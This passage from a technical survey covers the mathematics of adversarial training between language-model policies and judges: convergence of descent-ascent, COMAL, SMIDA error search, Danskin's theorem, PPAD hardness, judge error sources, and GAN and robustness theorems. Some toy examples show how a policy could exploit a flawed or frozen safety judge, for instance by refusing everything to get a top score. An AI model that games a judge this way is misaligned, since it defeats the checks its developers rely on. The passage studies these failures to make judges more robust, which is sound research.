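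Grimmer and colleagues also derived conditions for how much damping a game needs. For $xy + \tfrac{a}{2}(x^2-y^2)$ and a small step $s$, simultaneous descent-ascent converges near the saddle point if $a + \tfrac{s}{2}(a^2-1) > 0$. With a step of 0.1, the damping $a$ must exceed about 0.05, a tenth of the value in the example, and larger steps require more damping.

Damping shifts the equilibrium when it pulls the players towards a point other than the solution. KL regularisation usually has this effect, because the reference model it pulls the policy towards is rarely the solution. If the penalty in the example pulls both players towards their starting point $(1,0)$, it becomes $0.25(x-1)^2 - 0.25y^2$, and the equilibrium moves from $(0,0)$ to $(0.2, 0.4)$. Training then converges quickly, but the resulting policy still overuses exclamation marks.

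### Averages and last iterates

Older theory avoids the spiral by judging training on its average. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned over a run by playing the best single strategy, chosen in hindsight, against the same opponents. A method is no-regret if its average regret per round goes to zero whatever the opponent does.

Suppose $f$ is an expected payoff, and so linear in each player's probabilities. Let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the players' average strategies over the run, and let $R_x$ and $R_y$ be their average regrets. Because of linearity, the best fixed reply to all of the opponent's past strategies is also the best reply to their average. The minimising player's regret is therefore its average loss minus $\min_x f(x,\bar y)$, and the maximising player's is $\max_y f(\bar x,y)$ minus the same average. Adding the two cancels the average:

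$$\max_y f(\bar x, y) - \min_x f(x, \bar y) = R_x + R_y.$$

The left side is the total the two players could gain by deviating from their average strategies. If both regrets go to zero, so does this gain, and the average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium.

The exclamation-mark game shows the effect. Over the first 100 points of the widening spiral, the average is about $(-0.08, 0.24)$, at a distance of 0.26 from the saddle point, while the last iterate is at 1.64. (The average also drifts away if this run continues for long enough. The theorems need bounded strategies, and smaller steps for longer runs.)

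*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) examines this gap for language models. In its game, two policies answer the same prompt, a fixed preference model picks the better answer, and each policy trains to raise its win rate. An equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other. Several existing methods amount to multiplicative weights, a no-regret rule that multiplies each response's probability by the exponential of its payoff and then rescales. Their average iterates converge, but their last iterates did not converge on a test game with three responses.

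To use the average strategy, a developer would have to keep every checkpoint and draw one at random for each prompt. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues consider this too demanding in storage and deployment, and note that developers rarely do it. Averaging the checkpoints' weights leaves only one network to store and deploy, but that network doesn't play the average strategy, because a network's output is not linear in its weights. For example, a network that multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$ returns the input unchanged with weights $(1,1)$ and also with weights $(-1,-1)$. Averaging the two sets of weights gives $(0,0)$, and the resulting network returns zero for every input.

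Averaging also gives a weaker guarantee outside zero-sum games. Garrido-Merchán points out that no-regret self-play in general reaches only a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a probability distribution over pairs of strategies under which neither player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed strategy. The two players' choices can be correlated, so this need not be a Nash equilibrium. Damani and colleagues' combination of verifier and discriminator is a general-sum game, so the derivation above doesn't cover it.

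Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, prove a no-regret guarantee for a closely related problem. The learner is a simulator of an environment, and the opponent is a policy chosen to expose errors in the simulator's estimate of that policy's value. They bound the average error over all rounds in terms of the learner's regret and the fit of the best simulator available, and suggest that the framework extends to reward hacking. Each simulator is measured only against the policy of its own round, so the bound gives no guarantee for the final simulator against a new policy. The bound can also be loose. With rewards up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, no policy's value exceeds 100, but the bound multiplies a square root by 990, so it is uninformative until the quantity under the root falls to about 0.01.

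KL regularisation makes the last iterate converge, but to a regularised equilibrium that no longer guarantees a win rate of one half. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues show that, with a penalty of strength $\tau$ and a step $\eta \le \tau/(\tau^2+0.5)$, each update multiplies their bound on the KL divergence from this equilibrium by $1-\eta\tau/2$. This is linear convergence, meaning that the error falls by at least a fixed proportion per step. At $\tau = 0.1$ and the largest allowed step, 500 updates bring the bound to 0.7% of its initial value.

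The COMAL algorithm therefore solves the regularised game, makes the solution the new reference model, and repeats. In the exclamation-mark game, the first solution is $(0.2, 0.4)$. Once the penalty is centred on that point, the next solution is $(-0.12, 0.16)$, and every round cuts the distance from the true saddle point by a factor of $\sqrt5$. COMAL's last iterate converges to an unregularised equilibrium if at least one such equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the initial policy can produce. The preference model's errors carry over to the equilibrium, as they would with any fixed judge.

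### A search for a judge's mistakes with a unique equilibrium

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, prove last-iterate convergence for a game designed to find a judge's errors. The judge is an ensemble of preference models, each trained on different data. Given a prompt $x$ and two responses, each model estimates the probability that people prefer the first. The variance of these estimates measures how much the models disagree. If five models' estimates are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the variance is 0.15, and if all five are 0.9, it is zero.

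The game has two policies, a leader and a follower. The leader reads the prompt and writes a response $y$, then the follower reads both and writes an alternative $y'$. Training pushes the follower to increase the models' disagreement about the pair and the leader to reduce it. Pairs with high disagreement can then go to human annotators.

The theorems hold for any payoff $u(x,y,y')$, of which the variance is one case. Write $\pi$ for the leader's policy and $\omega$ for the follower's, each with a fixed reference policy. The objective is

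$$\min_\pi \max_\omega\; \mathbb{E}\big[u(x,y,y')\big] + \tau^L D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{\mathrm{ref}}) - \tau^F D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\omega\,\|\,\omega^{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where the follower's divergence is averaged over the leader's responses. With finitely many prompts and responses, this game always has a Stackelberg equilibrium. If both penalties are positive and the references give every response some probability, the equilibrium is unique, and Formenti and colleagues give it in closed form.

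The solution starts with the follower. Once $x$ and $y$ are fixed, its problem has the same form as ordinary training with a KL penalty, so its best policy is

$$\omega^*(y'\mid x,y) = \frac{\omega^{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x,y)\,\exp\big(u(x,y,y')/\tau^F\big)}{Z^F(x,y)},$$

where $Z^F$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Its payoff after the penalty is $\tau^F\log Z^F(x,y)$, which is the price the leader pays for choosing $y$. The leader therefore shifts its own reference towards responses with a low price:

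$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi^{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(-\tfrac{\tau^F}{\tau^L}\log Z^F(x,y)\big)}{Z^L(x)}.$$

Suppose each player has two responses, the references are uniform, and both penalties are 0.1. The follower's two responses are worth 0 and 0.1 if the leader chooses its first response, and 0 and 0.2 if the leader chooses its second.

- After the first response, $Z^F = \tfrac12(1+e) = 1.86$. The follower picks its better alternative with probability 0.73, and the leader's price is 0.062.
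- After the second, $Z^F = \tfrac12(1+e^2) = 4.19$. The follower picks its better alternative with probability 0.88, and the price is 0.143.
- The penalties are equal, so the leader's probabilities are proportional to 1/1.86 and 1/4.19. It picks the first response with probability 0.69.

Without penalties, the leader would always choose the first response.

To reach this equilibrium by repeated updates, Formenti and colleagues propose Stackelberg Mirror Descent-Ascent, or SMIDA. Both players start at their references. At each step, the algorithm computes the leader's current cost for each response,

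$$\hat r_t(x,y) = \sum_{y'}\omega_t(y'\mid x,y)\,u(x,y,y') - \tau^F D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\omega_t(\cdot\mid x,y)\,\|\,\omega^{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y)\big),$$

and then makes two updates, rescaling each so that the probabilities sum to 1:

$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t^{\,1-\eta^L\tau^L}\,(\pi^{\mathrm{ref}})^{\eta^L\tau^L}\,e^{-\eta^L \hat r_t}, \qquad \omega_{t+1} \propto \omega_t^{\,1-\eta^F\tau^F}\,(\omega^{\mathrm{ref}})^{\eta^F\tau^F}\,e^{\eta^F u}.$$

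Each new policy is a blend of the current policy and the reference, tilted towards lower cost for the leader or higher payoff for the follower. The step sizes $\eta^L$ and $\eta^F$ must satisfy $0 < \eta^L\tau^L < \eta^F\tau^F \le 1$, so the follower learns faster than the leader. This is called timescale separation, where one player learns so much faster than the other that it stays close to its best response.

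Under these conditions, the last iterate converges linearly to the unique equilibrium. Each player's KL divergence from equilibrium, in either direction, is at most a constant times $(1-\eta^L\tau^L)^t$ for the leader and a constant times $(1-\eta^F\tau^F)^t$ for the follower. In the example, a leader step size of 1 and a follower step size of 5 give factors of 0.9 and 0.5. After 5 steps, the follower's probabilities are within a percentage point of their final values. The leader picks the first response with probability 0.67 after 20 steps and 0.69 after 50.

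The follower's update does not contain $\pi_t$. In the tabular setting, the follower keeps a separate distribution for every response the leader might give, so the leader's choices never change the follower's problem. The follower converges independently of the leader, and the leader then solves a nearly fixed problem. This removes the feedback loop that caused the spiral in the exclamation-mark game.

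A neural network cannot keep the distributions separate. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token responses, and the follower uses the same weights for all of them, so training on the leader's current responses changes its replies to others. Formenti and colleagues report that their neural version was highly sensitive to learning rates and often unstable. Standard warm-up schedules did not help, so the team gradually raised the ratio of the two learning rates from 1 to its target. The theory suggests this remedy but does not cover it.

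The ensemble also stays fixed throughout the game. The theorem covers finding comparisons on which the models disagree, and it gives no guarantee about a judge retrained on them. Like Bukharin and colleagues' attack, the game misses errors that all the models share. Formenti and colleagues tested the search in small experiments but left open whether correcting the errors it finds makes the judge more robust.

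### One player with an easy problem

When the players are neural networks, the shared objective is generally not both convex in one player's weights and concave in the other's. Some guarantees still hold if one half of that condition is met. *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2020) allows the objective $f$ to be any smooth function of the minimising player's variables $x$, but requires it to be concave in the maximising player's variables $y$, which range over a bounded convex set.

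A simple enough discriminator can meet this requirement. If developers freeze a language model, use its internal activations as features, and train only a final logistic layer, the original adversarial objective is concave in that layer's weights, however complicated the policy is. The objective is no longer concave if they train the whole discriminator.

The theorem concerns the worst-case function $\Phi(x) = \max_y f(x,y)$, which is the minimising player's loss against a best response. Minimising $\Phi$ is NP-hard in general, so Lin and colleagues look instead for an $\epsilon$-stationary point, where the slope of $\Phi$ is at most $\epsilon$. They prove that gradient descent-ascent finds one if $x$ moves much more slowly than $y$. If $f$ is strongly concave in $y$, meaning that it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, the bound on the number of gradient computations grows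 as $1/\epsilon^2$. If $f$ is only concave in $y$, the bound grows as $1/\epsilon^6$. Halving $\epsilon$ therefore multiplies the bound by 4 in the first case and 64 in the second, or by 16 and 256 with noisy gradients from random batches.

Plain concavity is harder to handle partly because $\Phi$ can have corners. If $f = xy$ and $y$ lies between −1 and 1, then $\Phi(x)=|x|$, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at the solution. Lin and colleagues therefore measure the slope of a smoothed version of $\Phi$. If that slope is small, some nearby point is almost stationary for $\Phi$.

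The algorithm in the theorem also returns a randomly chosen value of $x$ from those it visited, rather than the last iterate. This is enough to show that the algorithm spends most of the run near stationary points, but not that it ends near one.

The player that learns more slowly acts as the leader, because the faster player has already adapted to its current strategy. The prover-verifier theorems require the verifier to lead, so the verifier should learn slowly and the provers fast. The formula for the optimal discriminator applies only if the discriminator re-optimises after every change in the policy, so in that setting the discriminator should learn faster than the policy.

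### Danskin's theorem and weak attackers

Adversarial training usually alternates between finding the worst input for the current model and taking a gradient step as if that input were fixed. Because the worst input depends on the model, it is not obvious that this step lowers the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, justifies the step. Aleksander Madry and colleagues relied on it in 2017 when they trained image classifiers against worst-case changes to the pixels.

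Suppose $f$ and its gradient in $x$ are continuous, and $y$ ranges over a closed and bounded set. If there is exactly one best attack $y^*(x)$, then

$$\nabla\Phi(x) = \nabla_x f\big(x, y^*(x)\big).$$

A small change in $x$ shifts the best attack, but at an interior maximum the slope of $f$ in $y$ is zero, so the shift has no first-order effect on $f$. For example, if $f = xy - \tfrac12y^2$, the best attack is $y = x$ and $\Phi(x) = \tfrac12x^2$. The slope of $\Phi$ is $x$, which equals the slope of $f$ in $x$ with $y$ held at its best value.

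The theorem applies only if the attacker finds the attack with the highest loss. Suppose a safety classifier has one adjustable weight $w$, currently 0, and its loss is $1+w$ on attack A and $2-w$ on attack B. B is the worst attack, and training on it raises $w$. If the attacker finds only A, training lowers $w$ instead. A step of 0.1 then reduces the loss on A from 1 to 0.9 but raises the worst-case loss from 2 to 2.1. The training log includes only the loss on A, so it shows an improvement even though the classifier has become more vulnerable to B.

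Small errors do less damage when $f$ is smooth and strongly concave in the attack. If the gradient changes by at most $\ell$ per unit of distance and the attacker stops within $\delta$ of the maximum, the gradient is off by at most $\ell\delta$. The step still points downhill as long as $\ell\delta$ is smaller than the true slope. An attacker that takes only one step per round is not necessarily close to its maximum, so Lin and colleagues' proof keeps it close by moving the other player slowly.

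Ties between attacks cause a separate problem. Take $f = 2x_1y + x_2$ with $y$ between −1 and 1, so that $\Phi = 2|x_1| + x_2$. At $x_1=x_2=0$, every attack $y$ is equally effective. A gradient descent step of size 0.1 against $y=1$ moves to $(-0.2,-0.1)$ and raises $\Phi$ from 0 to 0.3, although lowering $x_2$ alone would have reduced it. A judge with several equally bad weaknesses can therefore get worse when training corrects only one of them.

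Attacks on language models satisfy none of the favourable conditions. The attacker searches over discrete strings of text, so the loss has no gradient or concavity in the attacker's choice, and there is no practical way to verify that the attacker has found the worst string. Training therefore lowers the loss against the attacks this attacker finds, which may not be the worst ones.

### Cycles and missing equilibria

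Training can be unstable even when the model is small. Grimmer and colleagues trained a very small generative adversarial network on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images. The generator only adds a fixed vector to random noise, and the discriminator is a single logistic layer. Both started near a stationary point and used a step size of 0.2. Simultaneous descent-ascent spiralled away from that point, alternating updates settled into a stable cycle, and the extragradient method converged.

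With an added penalty of $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}$ times the squared size of each player's weights, simultaneous updates stopped diverging as $\alpha$ grew and fell into a limit cycle, a closed loop that attracts nearby paths. The loop then shrank and collapsed to a point between $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, a transition called a Hopf bifurcation.

The discriminator's side of this small game is concave, so a complicated discriminator did not cause the cycling. The game would come close to the setting of Lin and colleagues' theorem if the weights were bounded and the generator were much slower. That theorem does not apply to two full networks, because neither side is concave. Experiments with language models have since produced cycles too.

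Adversarial training may have no equilibrium to reach. In *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) prove this for several standard adversarial networks whose generator cannot reproduce the data. For example, suppose the data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the generator can output any normal distribution with standard deviation at most 1. If the generator chooses mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its samples are more concentrated around 0 than the data. The optimal discriminator then assigns a 1/3 probability of being real to a sample at 0 and a 99.5% probability to a sample at 4. The generator gains by shifting its whole distribution away from 0, but once the discriminator adjusts, the generator gains by moving back. The same thing happens from any starting point, because the data always have wider tails than the generator's samples.

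Farnia and Ozdaglar also tested whether successful training runs end at an equilibrium. They trained three common types of adversarial network on two image datasets, for 200,000 generator updates each. They then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 updates. At a Nash equilibrium, this extra training could not have lowered the generator's loss. In all six runs, the loss fell quickly while the images lost all their quality.

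Those runs had produced good images without reaching an equilibrium, so a policy can benefit from adversarial training that never formally converges. Each discriminator had provided a useful training signal while it kept learning but became easy to exploit once it stopped. The frozen-opponent test is a practical check for developers who want to keep the judge, since it needs only one further training run.

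Farnia and Ozdaglar propose a weaker goal, the proximal equilibrium, in which the discriminator may re-optimise within a limited distance whenever the generator moves. They prove that the best generator is part of such an equilibrium for Wasserstein networks, which replace the Jensen–Shannon divergence with a transport distance. This equilibrium assumes that the discriminator keeps learning, so it also doesn't apply to a frozen discriminator.

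Where an equilibrium does exist, gradient descent-ascent may still converge to it if training starts close enough. Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter proved this property, called local stability, in 2017 for the original adversarial network and for a regularised Wasserstein version. Their result assumes an equilibrium at which the generator matches the data, an assumption that fails in Farnia and Ozdaglar's examples. It also does not establish how close the start must be, so it cannot show that a run from an ordinary starting point will converge.

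### Stationary points that are not equilibria

A training run can converge to a point that is not an equilibrium. Gradient descent-ascent stops at stationary points, where each player's gradient is either zero or pushes the player against a limit on its weights. A player's gradient can be zero at the worst point for its objective as well as at the best.

Let a judge choose $x$ to minimise its loss and an attacker choose $y$ to maximise it, where the loss is

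$$f(x,y) = \tfrac12x^2 + xy + 0.1y^2.$$

With equal step sizes of 0.1, both players converge to $(0,0)$. If developers freeze the judge there, its loss becomes $0.1y^2$. The attacker is supposed to maximise this loss but has stopped at its minimum, so any change to the attack would increase it.

Training converges anyway because the judge adapts. When the attacker moves to $y$, the judge's best reply is $x=-y$, which lowers the loss to $-0.4y^2$. This defeats the attacker's move, but only while the judge is still learning. The point $(0,0)$ is a Stackelberg equilibrium with the attacker as leader. Deployment reverses the order of play, since users can choose their attacks after the judge is fixed.

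A faster attacker would have exposed the weakness in this example. If the attacker's steps are more than five times as large as the judge's, the pair moves away from $(0,0)$ instead of settling there. A stable training run with a slow attacker is therefore weak evidence that the judge is robust.

The mirror image of this game is harmless for a frozen judge. If $f = -0.1x^2 + xy - \tfrac12y^2$, training with equal step sizes again converges to $(0,0)$, but here that point is a Stackelberg equilibrium with the judge as leader. If the attacker replies optimally, with $y=x$, the loss is $0.4x^2$, so $x=0$ is the judge's best choice. The point is not a Nash equilibrium either, because the judge could lower its loss by moving while the attacker stood still. All gradients are zero at the stationary point in both games, so the two cases can't be distinguished by gradients alone.

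### How hard it is to find even a stationary point

Better algorithms can remove the spiral from $xy$, but *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gives strong evidence that no algorithm works for every smooth game. Deciding whether a game has a global saddle point, even an approximate one, is NP-hard. The paper therefore uses a weaker requirement, that neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by moving a distance of at most $\delta$.

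This condition gets stricter as $\delta$ grows. If $\delta$ is tiny, every point qualifies, because no player can change a smooth function much over so short a distance. If $\delta$ is as large as the whole space, the task is NP-hard. In between, when $\delta$ is below $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/L}$ for a function whose gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, a solution always exists, because it is essentially an approximate fixed point of gradient descent-ascent, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this continuous update has a fixed point.

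Daskalakis and colleagues prove that finding this equilibrium is PPAD-complete. The standard problem in the class PPAD involves a network of one-way paths that is far too large to write down. Given one end of one path, the task is to find another end. A path with a start must also have an end, so a solution exists, but following the path may take exponentially many steps. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is also PPAD-complete, and no one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem.

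Daskalakis and colleagues also proved, without relying on unproven complexity assumptions, that an algorithm that can only query the function and its gradient needs a number of queries exponential in at least one of four quantities: the dimension, the precision $1/\varepsilon$, and two measures of how fast the function and its gradient change. Finding a local minimum of a single smooth function to the same precision requires a number of queries proportional to $L/\varepsilon$.

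When one model trains alone with small enough steps, its loss falls at each step, so its parameters cannot return to earlier values. But in a zero-sum game, lowering one player's loss raises the other's, and the parameters can cycle without any quantity steadily falling.

The 2020 hardness proof used coupled constraints, under which the moves open to one player depend on the other's current position. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) extended the hardness to objectives as simple as a bilinear function when the two players have different constraints. A policy and a judge with separate weights are not coupled in this way, so neither result applied to them, and for several years it remained possible that their version of the problem was easy.

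Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, closed the gap by proving that the problem is PPAD-hard even when each player chooses freely from its own box of allowed values. Hardness proofs for general games often reward one player for imitating the other, which turns the game into a fixed-point problem. In a zero-sum game, this also rewards the other player for escaping, so the earlier proofs used the coupled constraints to force the players together. Bernasconi and Castiglioni let the players separate, and combined two hard problems so that the players' positions solve one if they stay apart and the other if they come together.

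Further results followed within months:

- *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) proves, for independent boxes, that every algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in the precision or the dimension. This holds whatever the truth about PPAD.
- Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, show that the problem remains PPAD-hard when the objective is a quadratic polynomial in which each variable appears in at most three terms.
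- Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, reduce the game to one number per player. A deterministic algorithm still needs a number of queries that grows at least as $1/\sqrt\epsilon$, so a tolerance a hundred times tighter raises the minimum tenfold.

The third result is milder than the others. Computation that grows as $1/\sqrt\epsilon$ is feasible in practice, and Kalavasis and colleagues prove hardness for algorithms whose running time would grow only with the number of digits of precision. The exponential bounds apply when there are many variables, as there are in neural networks.

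These worst-case results show that every efficient method fails on some smooth games, but they don't show that the loss of a particular policy and judge defines such a game. Grimmer and colleagues' small network converges with enough damping, and the tabular game of Formenti and colleagues has an explicit solution. But a convergence guarantee for two neural networks has to rely on some specific property of them beyond smoothness. The theorems also consider only whether training can reach a stationary point, and the next attacker may still be able to exploit a judge frozen there.

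## Limits set by model size and training data

Even if every player could find its best strategy, the judge would still have a finite number of weights and labelled examples, and either limit can leave it with errors for an attacker to exploit.

### Three sources of error

A hypothetical judge receives two facts about an exchange: whether the request was harmful and whether the reply refused it. The judge should accept refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, and reject the other two combinations. All four combinations are equally common.

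Suppose the judge adds a constant to one weight for each fact that holds, and accepts if the total is positive. No choice of weights gets all four cases right. The totals for the two cases it should accept add up to the same number as the totals for the two it should reject, so if the first two are both positive, at least one of the others must be too. The best such judge gets three cases right. Its remaining mistake is approximation error, the error that even the best judge in the class makes. More data won't help, but a bigger judge will, which is one reason verifier size matters in the prover-verifier experiments described later.

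A third weight, which applies only when both facts hold, lets the judge get all four cases right. But if the training data contain no refusals of harmless requests, the correct judge and a judge that accepts every refusal both fit the data perfectly. This is estimation error, because the data are not enough to determine which judge is correct. A policy trained against the judge that accepts every refusal can get the maximum score by refusing everything.

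Training may fail to find the right judge even when the data include all four cases. This failure is called optimisation error. For example, if the judge is a two-layer network with tanh units and every weight starts at zero, every gradient is zero and the judge keeps giving all exchanges the same score. Random starting weights avoid this problem, but the cycles and bad stationary points described in the previous section can still prevent training from reaching a solution that exists.

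A judge whose only problem is estimation error fits its training data but fails on new cases. If a judge can't fit its training data, as happened with the adversarial examples in a human red-teaming project discussed later, the cause is approximation error or optimization error. Retraining the same judge from a different start, and then training a larger one, can help tell these two apart.

Ordinary held-out tests can miss estimation error because the held-out data often have the same gaps as the training data. In the example, the wrong judge scores 100% on a test set that contains no refusals of harmless requests. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes more generally that a reward model with high accuracy on held-out comparisons may not be robust once a policy trains against it.

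*Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) explains that a reward model learned from finitely many comparisons misranks a pair of responses when its estimation error exceeds the true margin between them. If two responses differ by 0.2 points and the model's estimate of the difference is off by 0.3 in the wrong direction, the model scores the worse response higher. More comparisons reduce this kind of error, but they can't supply information that comparisons don't contain. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies a transformer that reads a person's past choices between responses to infer what that person values. It proves that such choices alone are not enough to adapt reliably to new people, even with infinite data and perfect optimisation.

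### Distributions that a small discriminator cannot tell apart

A co-trained discriminator has approximation error because its size is limited. An unrestricted discriminator would detect any difference between the policy's distribution and the human one, but Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) prove in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that one with $p$ weights can miss a very large difference. A generator can go undetected while producing only a small part of the target distribution.

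The proof works by counting discriminators. In an example with 1,000 discriminators, each scoring responses between 0 and 1, the generator produces only 600 human responses, drawn at random and each produced equally often. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a given discriminator's average score on these 600 differs from its average on all human text by more than 0.1 is at most $2e^{-12}$. The probability that any of the 1,000 discriminators shows such a gap is therefore at most 1.2%. For a million discriminators, 950 responses are enough, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of discriminators.

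A neural network has infinitely many possible weight settings, but nearby settings give nearly the same scores. Arora and colleagues therefore cover the space of weights with a fine grid, apply the counting argument to the grid points, and show that every other setting is close enough to one of them. The logarithm of the number of grid points is roughly proportional to $p$. When the discriminator's objective is the difference between its two average scores, the required number of responses is

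$$m \ge \frac{c\,p\,\log(Lp/\epsilon)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest gap in average score the generator may leave, $L$ bounds how fast the output changes with the weights, and $c$ is a constant the theorem leaves unspecified. With probability at least $1-e^{-p}$, no discriminator in the class separates $m$ random samples from the full distribution by more than $\epsilon$. If $c=1$, $L=10$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and the discriminator has a million weights, $m$ is about 1.8 billion. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{94}$ twenty-token strings, so even a tiny fraction of them would far outnumber the samples.

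The discriminator's size sets the limit, so more human text does not help it. The $m$ responses can all be new, so the generator does not have to copy the training set.

The same theorem also implies that, with enough samples, a small discriminator's measured gap is close to the true gap, so it cannot score well just by memorising the training text. An unrestricted discriminator can perfectly separate two samples from the same continuous distribution, which puts the measured Jensen–Shannon divergence at its maximum of $\log 2$ although the true divergence is zero. Enlarging a discriminator can therefore reduce approximation error but increase estimation error.

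The counting argument also applies to a language model policy that memorises one random human reply for each prompt and repeats it whenever the prompt recurs. If there are at least $m$ equally common prompts, some policy of this kind passes every discriminator of the given size, even though its replies to any single prompt have no variety. But for a discriminator with a billion weights, $m$ runs into the trillions under the same assumptions. An ordinary training run has far fewer prompts, so the theorem doesn't show that such a policy would pass.

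### Equilibria with mixtures of generators

Arora and colleagues use the counting argument again to prove that an approximate equilibrium exists, meaning one where neither player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating. Their generator is a mixture of networks that picks one at random for each sample. If a single network can get arbitrarily close to producing any chosen output, an infinite mixture can reproduce the target distribution. A random selection of about $p\log(p/\epsilon)/\epsilon^2$ networks from that mixture, up to constants and smoothness terms, is enough to prevent any discriminator with $p$ weights from gaining more than $\epsilon$. As in the tabular game, the discriminator outputs ½ for everything at this equilibrium, so it can't be used to judge samples.

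They also combine the mixture into one larger network, with an extra component that selects one generator at a time. This network needs on the order of $p^2$ parameters, again ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the tolerance.

This is consistent with Farnia and Ozdaglar's examples of GANs that have no Nash equilibrium. The generators in those examples are too limited to reproduce the data, whereas the mixture is large enough that the discriminator cannot distinguish its output from the data.

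The theorem requires more generators than the discriminator has weights, so Arora and colleagues tested a much smaller mixture of five generators and five discriminators. On CIFAR-10 images, its Inception score, an automatic measure of image quality and variety, was 7.72, compared with 11.24 for real images. A single generator and discriminator scored 7.16, and a single pair with five times as many parameters scored 7.34. The mixture's improvement therefore wasn't due only to its larger size, but the experiment doesn't show that training reached the equilibrium in the theorem.

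### The birthday-paradox test

Low-variety solutions exist, but training may not find them. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) tests whether it does, using the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. Similarly, if a generator chooses uniformly among $N$ outputs, a sample of about $\sqrt N$ is likely to contain duplicates. The test draws a batch of images, uses a program to select the twenty most similar pairs, and asks a person whether any pair is a duplicate.

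A standard adversarial network trained on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, produced duplicate faces in at least half of its batches of about 400. This suggests that it could generate fewer than $400^2 = 160{,}000$ distinct faces. The duplicates did not closely match any training photograph, so the network had not simply memorised the data. A different design, which also trains a network to map images back to the generator's input, needed batches of 1,000 to produce duplicates as often, which implies about a million distinct faces.

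Variety differed greatly between categories. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, duplicates became likely in batches of 50 for cars, but not until batches reached 500 for aeroplanes. These batch sizes correspond to about 2,500 distinct cars and 250,000 distinct aeroplanes.

Arora and Zhang also varied the discriminator's size, changing only the network's width. The estimated number of distinct faces grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size and then levelled off. This is roughly what the theorem suggests, though they call the experiment crude.

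The test can make a generator's variety look too low when the generator produces some outputs much more often than others. If a generator produces one image 10% of the time and never repeats any other, a batch of 20 contains a duplicate with probability 0.61. This generator is flawed because it overproduces one image, but it can still produce many others. For text, the person comparing outputs must also decide whether two differently worded replies count as duplicates.

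### The law of robustness

A judge is hard to fool with small edits if its score changes slowly as the input changes. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input. If a judge's constant is 2, moving an input by a distance of 0.1 changes the score by at most 0.2.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that a smooth fit takes many more parameters than a rough one. Fitting $n$ labels takes about $n$ parameters, just as solving $n$ equations takes $n$ unknowns. Fitting them with a small Lipschitz constant takes about $nd$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. Ignoring logarithms, every model with $p$ parameters that fits the training labels to a mean squared error of at most $\sigma^2-\epsilon$ satisfies

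$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The model's output changes smoothly with its weights, and the weights are not astronomically large.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or are a mixture of groups that do. This means that any smooth function takes nearly its average value on almost all inputs, as happens with high-dimensional normal distributions.
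- The labels contain noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and the model fits them more closely than the noise should allow. It has therefore memorised some of the noise.

The proof again counts functions. Suppose each label is randomly +1 or −1. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant $\mathcal{L}$ stays near its average on most inputs, so it matches all $n$ labels with probability at most about $e^{-nd/\mathcal{L}^2}$. A class with $p$ weights contains roughly $e^p$ distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to match all the labels only if $p$ is at least about $nd/\mathcal{L}^2$.

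Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with earlier results on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. If the images effectively have between 15 and 150 dimensions, a smooth fit should need about $10^6$ to $10^7$ parameters. In experiments by Madry and colleagues, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison "highly speculative", partly because nobody knows the images' effective dimension.

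The constants in the theorem are too loose for predictions of this kind, so the law is better read as describing how the required model size grows. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) gives explicit constants and extends the law to dependent training examples. If $\epsilon=0.1$ and the isoperimetry constant is 1, its version of the original bound forces a Lipschitz constant above 1 only when $nd$ is more than 26 million times $p$, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

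### What the law means for text classifiers

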